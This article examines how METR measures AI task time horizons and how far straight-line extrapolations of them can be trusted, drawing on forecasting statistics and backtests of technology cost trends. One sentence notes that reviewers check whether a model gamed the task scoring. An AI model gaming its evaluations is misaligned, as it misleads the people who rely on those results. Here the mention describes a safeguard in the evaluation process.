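# How reliable are straight-line extrapolations of AI task horizons?

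## What a time horizon is and what it means to extend the line

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate. The usual rate is 50%, and a time horizon given without a rate uses 50%. METR, a research group that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper.

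Ordinary benchmarks quickly become obsolete. Models start near zero and improve until they solve nearly everything, and then researchers write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts models from 2019 and 2026 on the same scale. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, the best models of successive years lie close to a straight line. People extend that line to predict when AI will be able to do longer tasks.

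People have extended the line a long way. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite the chart as proof that machines will soon match skilled humans at most things, and company heads who have changed strategy because of it. It also reports that MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Even a member of METR's own staff, Sydney Von Arx, is cited by the journalist Derek Thompson on the many ways people read too much into it. Most of the misreadings come from not knowing how METR makes the chart.

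### From timed humans to a curve

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to work through a set of tasks (the task suite) as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. The first suite held 169 tasks, nearly all computing work, with lengths from a few seconds to about ten hours. David Rein, who co-wrote the March 2025 paper, gave examples in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One task of a few seconds is to pick, from a list of file names, the file most likely to contain a password. A task of several minutes is to write 20 or 30 lines of code that process a small data file. One task of about eight hours is to repair a neural network after part of its contents has been scrambled.

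When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long (the square root of 30 × 120), while an ordinary average would give 75. Some people take many times longer than others, and the geometric mean stops a single slow attempt from dominating. METR excludes failed attempts. Rein would have liked to use them, since an expert's failure is some evidence that a task is hard, but that would have required many more attempts at each task. For 21 of the 169 tasks, METR had no suitable human time, so its researchers estimated one.

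METR then connects the model to software that lets it run commands on a computer, and generally gives it the same instructions and tools the humans had. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results, each model makes six independent attempts at each task. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human level. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the model gamed the scoring. The result for each model is a list of tasks, with the time each takes humans and the share of the model's attempts that succeeded.

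Models succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones. METR summarises that decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 1 down to near 0 as tasks lengthen:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted to the model's record. The fit gives closely related tasks less weight so that a large family of near-copies does not dominate the result. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is equivalent to setting the odds of success to (h/t)^β. Only ratios of task times matter, so going from 10 minutes to 20 cuts the odds by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

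Suppose a model tries each of three tasks ten times. It succeeds eight times at a task that takes humans 15 minutes, five times at a one-hour task and twice at a four-hour task. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three results. The odds of success are then 60/t, or 4 to 1 at 15 minutes (80%), even at one hour (50%) and 1 to 4 at four hours (20%). For a two-hour task, which the model never tried, the curve predicts odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. This model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

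Those figures are close to real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes in the March 2025 paper and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The headline 50% figure can mislead on its own, because a model that completes some hour-long tasks may still be unreliable on tasks a quarter as long.

The 80% time horizon is calculated from the same two numbers as the 50% time horizon, rather than measured separately, and always equals h divided by 4^(1/β). As a result, a model that gets better at very long tasks can flatten its curve and so lower its 80% time horizon, as one of the paper's main authors pointed out in a note that METR published in January 2026. Readings at still higher success rates would be even less reliable. In the invented example the 99% time horizon would be 36 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. According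 to the note, measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

### What the number does not mean

The January 2026 note defines a time horizon as the serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to two hours of a human's work. The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an AI can run by itself. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR explains, so the model may need only a fraction of the two hours. An agent that runs for days does not necessarily have a long time horizon. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them side by side. Debugging a complex system may be a long task, because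 each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% is also an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length is therefore only a rough guide to whether a given model can do it.

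Finally, the people whose completion times determine each task's length were new to the task. METR compares them with a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would often need much longer than an employee who already knows the project. This is one of several reasons a time horizon does not translate directly to performance on real work.

### From many models to a line

Each model supplies one point: its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its time horizon on the vertical. METR fits a straight line through the frontier models, meaning those at or near the best of their day:

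ln h = a + b × T

T is the release date in years and b is the slope, so the frontier time horizon doubles every ln 2 / b years. In the March 2025 paper, the line ran from GPT-2, a 2019 model with a time horizon of a few seconds at most, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour. The doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At the 80% success rate, METR found shorter time horizons but almost the same doubling time, 213 days.

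On AXRP, Rein followed such a line backward from time horizons of about two hours in September 2025, halving them for every seven months. Exact calculation gives one hour in February 2025, half an hour in July 2024 and about six minutes in March 2023. On METR's March 2025 suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had one of a little over five minutes.

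A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. With a doubling time of seven months, that is 2^1.71, or about 3.3-fold a year. METR has since revised its original task suite, TH1, twice, releasing TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026, and its recent doubling times are shorter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TH2, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is 2^3.33, or about tenfold a year. The table adds a one-year doubling time for comparison and shows how long the time horizon takes to grow from one hour to 167 hours, a working month, at each pace.

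| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from one hour to one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 7.4 years |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 4.3 years |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 2.2 years |

The slope of the line matters far more to a long forecast than the height of any point. METR's researchers illustrated this with o1, an OpenAI model of late 2024 with a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a time horizon of one working month would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218 days per doubling they assumed. If they had overstated o1's time horizon by a factor of two, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years. The slope is also more robust than the heights. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every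 variation of the analysis, while individual time horizons moved much more.

### The forecast of March 2025 and what it left out

The March 2025 paper extended its line to a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 59 minutes, so reaching a month requires a 170-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, that takes 4.3 years from February 2025. METR's central estimate was also mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The January 2026 note gives the date more loosely, as 2030. METR concluded that if the results carried over to real software work, then within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a human a month.

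An interval of two years is narrow for a forecast that far ahead because it reflects how precisely the existing measurements fix the line. Redrawing the sample of tasks and runs many times gives a slightly different slope each time, and so a different forecast date. For example, 7.4 doublings take 3.5 years at 171 days each and 5.0 years at 249. METR stated that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work.

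The paper noted that limits on the supply of computing power could slow the trend, and that AI systems taking over part of AI research could speed it up. It also noted that developers had begun to train models specifically to carry out long chains of actions, which might produce lasting faster growth or a single jump. The pace METR reports has since changed by more than the interval allowed for. On the TH1.1 suite, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and Kinniment and colleagues reported a still shorter one, 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from February 2025, the line would reach a horizon of one working month in spring 2027, more than two years before the central estimate and well outside the interval.

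A separate doubt is whether the trend applies to real work, and it would remain even if the line were perfectly straight. The tasks in the suite have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and none requires consulting a colleague. Most projects that take a person a month are not like that. The January 2026 note asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. The note argues that this question has no right answer because the suite had no tasks in which a model works back and forth with a human. A forecaster could correctly predict the month in which the line crosses 167 hours and still be wrong about what companies can hand over to AI that month.

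How much weight the extrapolation deserves depends on how far a trend that has been straight for years is likely to stray, and on how much we can learn about useful work from a point on this line. The extrapolation itself leaves out both.

### Terms for judging a forecast

A forecast's lead time is how far ahead it looks. For the one-month forecast of March 2025, it was a little over four years. We could wait until 2029 to learn whether forecasts with such a lead time can be trusted, but a backtest, which some researchers call hindcasting, is quicker. The tester fits a method to data up to some past date, forecasts later data that the method has not seen, and records the error. For example, one could fit a line to the models released by the end of 2023, use it to forecast the time horizon at the end of 2025, and compare the forecast with what METR measured then. The fit must exclude the later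 data. The close match in Rein's count back along the line is not evidence of forecasting skill, because the line had been fitted partly to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4. Backtests also work on other technologies, many of which have much longer records than AI agents do.

The log error, ln(actual) − ln(forecast), is a suitable measure of forecast error for quantities that grow by multiplication, such as time horizons. If the forecast is four hours, the log error is +0.69 when the actual time horizon is eight hours and −0.69 when it is two. The two errors are the same size because the forecast is off by a factor of two in both cases, even though it is four hours too low in the first and only two hours too high in the second. Log error also converts easily into time. On a line with a seven-month doubling time, being wrong by a factor of two means being seven months early or late, and being wrong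 by a factor of ten means about 23 months. On a line that doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold error means about a year.

A confidence interval covers an estimate, such as a slope, while a prediction interval covers a future value. The prediction interval has to be wider because it allows for the scatter of individual cases and for whatever happens in the meantime, as well as for error in the estimate. For example, a century of records may fix a town's average yearly rainfall to within a couple of centimetres, yet next year may be twenty centimetres wetter than average. More records would narrow the confidence interval around the average but barely change the prediction interval for next year. METR's two-year interval concerns a future date, as a prediction interval would, but it assumes that the trend does not change, so it is closer to a confidence interval for the date when the existing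 line crosses 167 hours.

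## Why the error of a trend forecast grows with distance

A true prediction interval should be wider than METR's two-year interval, and how much wider depends largely on whether a quantity that strays from its trend line returns to it or keeps growing from its new level. The two cases look much alike on a chart covering a few years, but they imply very different errors five or ten years ahead.

### Two models behind one straight line

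Let y be the natural logarithm of some quantity read once a year, such as a time horizon or the price of a solar panel. The fixed trend line has the form

y = a + μ × year + e

where μ is the drift and e is that year's deviation from the line. Each deviation is independent of the one before, so an unusually good year leaves no trace in the next. The random walk with drift has the form

y = (last year's y) + μ + n

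where n is the year's shock. The standard deviation of n is the volatility, K. This year's shock becomes part of the level from which next year's growth starts, and nothing later takes it away.

Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year and the trend line puts it at 4 today, but it is actually at 8. The fixed trend line forecasts 8 for next year, because the line will have risen to 8 by then and the quantity should be back on it. The random walk forecasts 16, which is double the actual value. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, describes the random-walk forecast as a trend line that is always "re-anchored" on the last observed value, whereas a regression line passes through the middle of the data and hardly moves when one new point arrives. The random walk can be sensible when the gap comes from a good discovery, because engineers will keep using it, and the fixed line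 can be sensible when the gap comes from a faulty reading, whose effect should not last.

*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a teaching note from Southern Methodist University, compares forecasts from a fixed trend line and a random walk, assuming the forecaster knows the drift exactly. Under the fixed trend line, the forecast error is the target year's deviation from the line. If deviations have standard deviation σ, the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96σ, whether the target is one year away or fifty. Under the random walk, the error is the sum of all the shocks up to the target year. If each year's shock is independent and has standard deviation K, the variances add, so the error after t years has variance t × K² and standard deviation K√t. An interval four years ahead is therefore twice as wide as an interval one year ahead. According to the note, most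 economists find the constant-width interval too optimistic, because outcomes fall outside it much more than 5% of the time, especially at long lead times.

Nobody knows the drift exactly, and estimating it makes both intervals widen faster. For a fixed trend line fitted to T years of data, Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the error variance as approximately

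σ² × (1 + 4/T + 12t/T² + 12t²/T³)

With 20 years of data, the multiplier on σ² rises from 1.23 at a lead time of one year to 1.65 at ten years, so the interval becomes only 16% wider. For a random walk with the same length of record, the multiplier on K² rises from 1.05 to 15, so the interval becomes almost four times as wide.

### Deriving the random-walk error

The random-walk multipliers come from a short derivation, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out for technology costs. Here t is the lead time in years, not the length of a task. Starting from today's value y₀, the value after t years will be

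y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ)

The forecaster knows y₀ but has to estimate the drift, and does so by averaging the last m yearly changes. Call that estimate μ̂. The forecast is y₀ + μ̂t, and subtracting it from the actual value gives the log error:

log error = t(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ)

The sum of future shocks has variance tK². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m independent changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. The error formula multiplies the mistake in the drift by t, which multiplies its variance by t². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add:

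variance of the log error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if we knew the drift exactly. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope. A line that is slightly too steep misses by a little more each year, so this part of the error grows in proportion to the lead time, while the part from accumulated shocks grows only with its square root. Some forecasting methods leave out the second term. Snyder, Ord and Koehler, in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, call one of them the "plug-in" method because it puts the estimates into the formula as if they were the true values.

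Suppose the volatility is 0.3 and the drift is estimated from five yearly changes. A typical shock then makes a year's growth about 1.35 times larger or smaller than usual, since e^0.3 is about 1.35. The standard deviation of the log error is the square root of its variance, and raising e to that power turns it into a factor.

| Lead time | Future shocks (t) | Slope error (t²/5) | Multiplier | Standard deviation of log error | Factor |
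|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1.64 | 5.2 |

The last column gives a miss of one standard deviation. If the ten-year forecast is 100 hours, the range within one standard deviation runs from about 19 to about 520 hours. Even if errors were normally distributed and the volatility were known exactly, the actual value would fall outside that range about one time in three.

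### What a short record costs

Future shocks and slope error contribute equally when the lead time equals the length of the record, which is five years in the table. At longer lead times, slope error contributes more. Using ten yearly changes instead of five reduces the ten-year multiplier from 30 to 20, and using twenty reduces it to 15. A longer record can never reduce it below 10, because future shocks alone contribute that much. At a volatility of 0.3, a multiplier of 10 still means a typical miss by a factor of 2.6.

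Measuring the quantity more often over the same period does not improve the estimate of its drift. When a forecaster averages the yearly changes, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. Monthly readings over five years therefore give the same estimate as yearly ones, with the same error. If progress in AI is a random walk, dozens of models released over six years still provide only six years of evidence about its drift, although they improve the estimate of its volatility and help average out measurement errors.

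The estimate also depends heavily on where the record begins. Nau shows this with the S&P 500 share index, which grew by an average of about 0.56% a month from 1950 to 2009 but rose quickly in the 1950s and stagnated in the 1970s. A forecast based on only one of those decades would be very different. A longer record improves the estimate unless the drift has changed, in which case the old data mislead. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record in their backtests from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecast errors fell roughly as the formula predicts for a constant drift. They concluded that the longest available record was best for the technologies they studied.

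A short record also makes the estimate of volatility uncertain. With five yearly changes, there is a 9% chance that the estimate is less than half the true value. With twenty changes, the chance is below one in a thousand. A forecaster who happens to have seen only calm years will draw the interval too narrow and cannot tell from the data that it is too narrow.

Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has a similar bell shape but thicker tails, corrects for this. If the shocks are normal, the log error divided by its true standard deviation is also normal. Dividing by an estimate instead gives larger values whenever the estimate is too low, which thickens the tails. With m changes, the result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, because estimating the drift uses up one. Five changes therefore leave four degrees of freedom, and fewer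 degrees of freedom mean thicker tails.

An 80% interval then extends 1.53 standard deviations on each side of the forecast instead of 1.28. In the ten-year example, this widens the range from a factor of 8 either way to a factor of 12. A 95% interval extends 2.78 standard deviations instead of 1.96, which widens the range from a factor of 25 to a factor of 96. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes in the record. This factor is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33. It is infinite for three changes, so Farmer and Lafond could not run their test on records that short.

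These thick tails appear even if every shock is normally distributed, because the forecaster does not know the true volatility. Farmer and Lafond also simulated random walks whose shocks had thick tails. These shocks increased errors mostly at short lead times and had little effect at long ones, where many shocks average out.

### Shocks that come in runs

The derivation assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but in real technologies, good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond estimated the correlation between successive shocks separately for 53 improving technologies and set aside eight series with implausible estimates. Of the remaining 45, 35 showed a positive correlation. Some of it may come from how the data were recorded, since many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes successive changes positively correlated.

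Their correction lets part of each shock arrive a year late:

yearly change = μ + v + θ × (last year's v)

The v's are independent, and θ sets how much of each one carries over into the next year. With θ = 0.63, a shock that raises the quantity by 10% this year raises it by roughly another 6% next year, so its lasting effect is 1 + θ times its first effect. The variance of the yearly changes does not fully reflect this, because the two parts of the effect fall in different years. That variance is 1 + θ² times the variance of v, while the variance of the lasting effects is (1 + θ)² times the variance of v. For θ = 0.63, the second is 1.9 times the first, so a forecaster who treats the yearly changes as independent will underestimate long-range variance by almost half, even if they know the drift exactly.

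Farmer and Lafond keep the point forecast as it was and change only the error around it:

variance of the log error = K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(t + t²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

K is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Setting θ to zero gives back K² × (t + t²/m). With θ = 0.63 and five yearly changes, the multiplier on K² at ten years rises from 30 to 51, and the typical miss grows from a factor of 5.2 to a factor of 8.5. One year ahead, the correction makes almost no difference.

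The formula is exact if the forecaster knows the volatility. When the volatility is estimated, Farmer and Lafond again use the Student t distribution, as an approximation. They found it excellent for records of more than 30 changes but noticeably off for very short ones, so they used simulation for their own tests with five changes.

The value of θ is less secure than the formula. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match those in their backtests, but a weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25. Short series give poor estimates of θ, which may explain the gap. The higher value may also make up for other faults in the model, such as failing to allow for drifts that change. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used the same method in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and state that one of its purposes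 is to raise the theoretical errors to the level of the observed ones. The higher value is therefore best read as an allowance for whatever makes real forecasts worse than the simple formula predicts, and only partly as a measurement of how shocks carry over.

### Noise that the next reading undoes

A measurement error distorts two successive yearly changes in opposite directions. If a test overstates a model's ability this year, the change from last year will look too large, and the change to next year will look too small because it is measured from an inflated level. A real shock to ability of the same size would raise this year's change and leave next year's unaffected.

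Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, gives the algebra. Let real shocks have variance S² and reading errors variance E². Each yearly change contains one real shock and two reading errors, one from each end, so its variance is S² + 2E². Neighbouring changes share one reading error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −E². Noisy readings thus make successive changes negatively correlated. The result has the same form as Farmer and Lafond's model with a negative θ. (Pollock writes the model with a minus sign, so his θ is positive where theirs is negative.)

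Treating all of S² + 2E² as the variance of permanent shocks overstates long-range error, because reading errors do not accumulate over time. They affect a forecast's error only through the first and last readings of the record, which set the slope and the starting point, and the future reading used to check the forecast. They contribute 2E² × (1 + t/m + t²/m²) to the variance, an expression that Clements and Hendry derived for the case with no permanent shocks. With five yearly changes (m = 5) and a lead time of ten years (t = 10), the bracket equals 7, whereas the multiplier for permanent shocks is 30.

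In the example with a volatility of 0.3, if half the variance of the yearly changes comes from reading errors, each reading is off by about 15%. The typical miss at ten years is then a factor of 3.6, compared with 5.2 from the uncorrected formula. Farmer and Lafond's formula also gives 3.6 with θ = −0.27. The table compares this case with the others, all with five yearly changes and a measured volatility of 0.3.

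| Yearly changes | Multiplier at 1, 5 and 10 years | Factor at 1, 5 and 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half the variance is reading error (θ = −0.27) | 1.2, 6.5, 18.5 | 1.4, 2.1, 3.6 |
| Independent shocks (θ = 0) | 1.2, 10, 30 | 1.4, 2.6, 5.2 |
| Weak carry-over (θ = 0.25) | 1.2, 13, 41 | 1.4, 3.0, 6.8 |
| Strong carry-over (θ = 0.63) | 1.2, 16, 51 | 1.4, 3.4, 8.5 |

One-year errors are almost identical in all four rows, so checking forecasts a year ahead would not show which row applies. Yet the largest ten-year factor is more than twice the smallest.

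Noise also makes the last reading a poor starting point for a forecast. Pollock shows that the best estimate of the current level is a weighted average of past readings, with weights that shrink by a constant ratio with each step back in time. In the example where reading error makes up half the variance, the latest reading gets a weight of 73%, the one before it 20% and the one before that 5%, after adjusting the older readings for drift. When noise is very heavy, the wrong model can forecast better than the right one. Clements and Hendry simulated a random walk whose shocks were almost entirely undone a step later, and a plain trend line predicted it more accurately than the correct model whenever the record was shorter than 100 observations. The correct model had an extra quantity to estimate, and the trend line gained more accuracy by averaging over the noise than it lost by ignoring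 the small part of each shock that lasted.

### What ordinary regression assumes

Ordinary regression picks the line that minimises the sum of the squared deviations of the points from it. Its standard intervals assume that the trend line is fixed and that the deviations from it are independent of each other. METR's formula for the growth of time horizons, ln h = a + b × T, has this form once a deviation is added for each model.

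If shocks are permanent, regression still gives a reasonable estimate of the slope. Clements and Hendry calculate that the estimate's variance is only about a fifth larger than that of the average yearly change. But the regression understates the uncertainty of its estimate. They simulated many random walks of 100 observations, with growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%, and fitted a trend line to each. The reported standard error for the growth rate averaged 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.51 points across simulations, about twelve times as much. The discrepancy grows with the square root of the length of the record, so it is smaller for short series.

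A straight line fitted to a random walk seems more precise than it is for two reasons. Neighbouring points share nearly all their past shocks, so a hundred of them contain far less independent evidence than the regression formula assumes. The fitted line also follows whatever path the walk happened to take, so the points scatter little around it. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the slope is known precisely. The standard forecast interval also ignores how new shocks accumulate as the line is extended.

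The opposite mistake, treating data that follow a fixed trend as a random walk, is just as easy to make, and it overstates the uncertainty. When Clements and Hendry generated data from a fixed trend line with independent deviations and analysed them as a random walk, the reported standard error of the growth rate was 0.71 percentage points, while the estimates actually varied by 0.07. Someone who switches to a random walk merely to be cautious may get an interval too wide to be of much use.

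The first mistake seems to be more common. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals* that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data would suggest. Real series also need not match either a trend line or a random walk. Clements and Hendry tried both models on the United Kingdom's net national income from 1870 to 1993, with forecasts up to a century ahead. The trend line's 95% intervals were generally too narrow, and the random walk's were too wide. When they moved the starting point forward year by year, the simple trend line was the least accurate of the four models they compared at lead times of up to 50 years. Trend lines did better at longer lead times, but there were few forecasts to compare.

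One informal check is how often the data cross the fitted line. In the simulated examples of *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, points scattered around a fixed trend line cross it constantly, while a random walk stays on one side for long stretches. Lafond and colleagues applied several formal tests of the same distinction to costs and cumulative production for 51 products. The results generally favoured a model of yearly changes in which shocks persist, but they caution that such tests are unreliable in small samples. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series, often only 15 or 20 years long, were too short for the tests to be useful, and the record of AI time horizons is shorter still. Farmer and Lafond therefore judged the models by how well they forecast, pooling the errors from all 53 technologies.

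## How trend forecasts did across many technologies

Some researchers have tested trend forecasts on one technology at a time. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of research on trend extrapolation, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the number of transistors on computer processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. Every actual value in that period fell inside their prediction intervals, but the lead time was short and the trend is one of the steadiest in the history of technology. To get more evidence, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, and later at Oxford, ran backtests on dozens of technologies and pooled the errors.

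### Six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the yearly cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. The records were 10 to 39 years long. They tested six formulas that earlier researchers had proposed for the way costs fall, of which two matter most here:

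Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−s × year)

Wright's law: cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers now use the term for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year. The cost depends only on the date, as the time horizon does in METR's line. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacturing, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. B, s and w are constants fitted to each technology. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%.

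Of the other four formulas, one relates cost to the current year's production, to capture economies of scale, and another is Wright's law with a one-year delay. The remaining two add either the date or the current year's production to Wright's law as a second variable.

For every technology and every feasible past date, Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the data available by then, forecast the later years and recorded the log errors. The formula that added the date to Wright's law fitted past costs closely, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. Its extra adjustable constant had allowed it to fit chance variations in past costs that did not recur.

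Wright's law gave the best forecasts of the remaining five formulas, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law did slightly worse at long lead times, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Wright's law forecasts the cost at a given level of production, and the test used actual production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, with beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium among the easiest to forecast.

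Nagy and colleagues described how errors grew using the square root of the size of the log error, because it rose in nearly a straight line with lead time, by about 0.025 a year. If the root starts at 0.5, the log error is 0.25 and the forecast misses by 28%. After 20 years, the root reaches 1.0 and the forecast misses by a factor of 2.7.

Forecast errors for individual technologies can grow faster than that. Nagy and colleagues used solar data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected to be off by about a factor of two for 2020 and a factor of five for 2030, so the root error would grow almost twice as fast as the average.

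### Eight thousand forecasts with six years of data each

Nagy and colleagues had started each forecast from the fitted trend line. Farmer and Lafond instead started from the last observed value, as the random walk with drift requires, and found that this made short-range forecasts more accurate on average. Their main aim was to find out whether forecasters can predict the size of their errors.

Most of the data came from the same online collection, the Performance Curve Database. Removing near-duplicates left 66 technologies, and dropping 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen left 53. The 13 include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year over the period the data covered.

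For each technology, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and volatility from six successive years of data, which give five yearly changes. They forecast every later year on record, then moved the six-year window forward by one year and repeated this until the data ran out. This produced 8,212 forecasts, the longest of them 73 years ahead. The main analysis used the 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. They chose short windows because longer ones would have left fewer forecasts to check. The window length also suits a comparison with AI, since METR's first trend line covered about six years.

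Raw errors shouldn't be pooled across technologies, because a 50% miss would be extraordinary for the price of milk but unremarkable for the price of computer memory. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each log error by the volatility they had estimated from the same six years, and then by the amount their error formula allows for the lead time. If all 53 technologies follow the same kind of random walk, the results should follow a single Student t distribution, regardless of technology or lead time.

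The forecast errors approximately followed the Student curve that the model predicts. Farmer and Lafond tested this by simulating 10,000 artificial datasets with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one. With strong carry-over of shocks from one year to the next (θ = 0.63), between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets deviated more from the curve than the real data did, depending on how they measured the distance. The real data are therefore compatible with that model. With weak carry-over (θ = 0.25), the figure was about 1% or less. The simplest formula, which assumes independent shocks, predicted squared errors only about half as large as those observed, so actual log errors were about 1.4 times as large as it predicts.

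Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match these same errors, so the agreement is less impressive than if they had fixed θ beforehand. But they adjusted only that one number, and it matched the errors at all 20 lead times, which no value was guaranteed to do.

The fit was poorest for the shortest and longest forecasts. One and two years ahead, errors were somewhat larger than the model predicted, though still within the range of the simulations. Up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast.

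The evidence for long lead times is also thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. A technology's share of the forecasts grows roughly with the square of the length of its record. US milk production, with a 79-year record, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts and for every forecast more than 34 years ahead. Even among forecasts up to 20 years ahead, it accounts for a fifth. Farmer and Lafond found that the overall pattern did not change when they gave each technology equal weight or removed half of them at random. These checks support the result up to about 20 years ahead, but longer-range forecasts come increasingly from a few old industries.

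### Knowing future production hardly helps

Lafond and colleagues also tested whether information about what drives progress improves on a plain trend. Using the same six-year windows on 51 of the 53 technologies, they compared Moore's law, the plain trend, with Wright's law, which uses production. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it each technology's true future production. In the large majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

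The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every five years, a 20% cost reduction per doubling and a 20% cost reduction every five years give identical forecasts. Cumulative production also smooths out most of the fluctuations that could distinguish the laws, because a single good or bad year changes the running total very little. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this effect, which implies that cumulative production is only 22% as volatile as production itself when production grows by about 10% a year.

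Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by Alberth in 2008, in which Wright's law did far better than a time trend. They attribute the two methods' similar performance in their own study to the steady growth of production in their data.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If factories began to expand solar production faster, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues pointed out that their database had too few such cases to show which law is right. AI forecasts have a similar problem, because the computing power that developers put into their models may not keep growing as fast as it has. Backtests on technologies whose inputs grew steadily give little guidance about what would happen if that growth slowed.

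### Trend models and experts on energy costs

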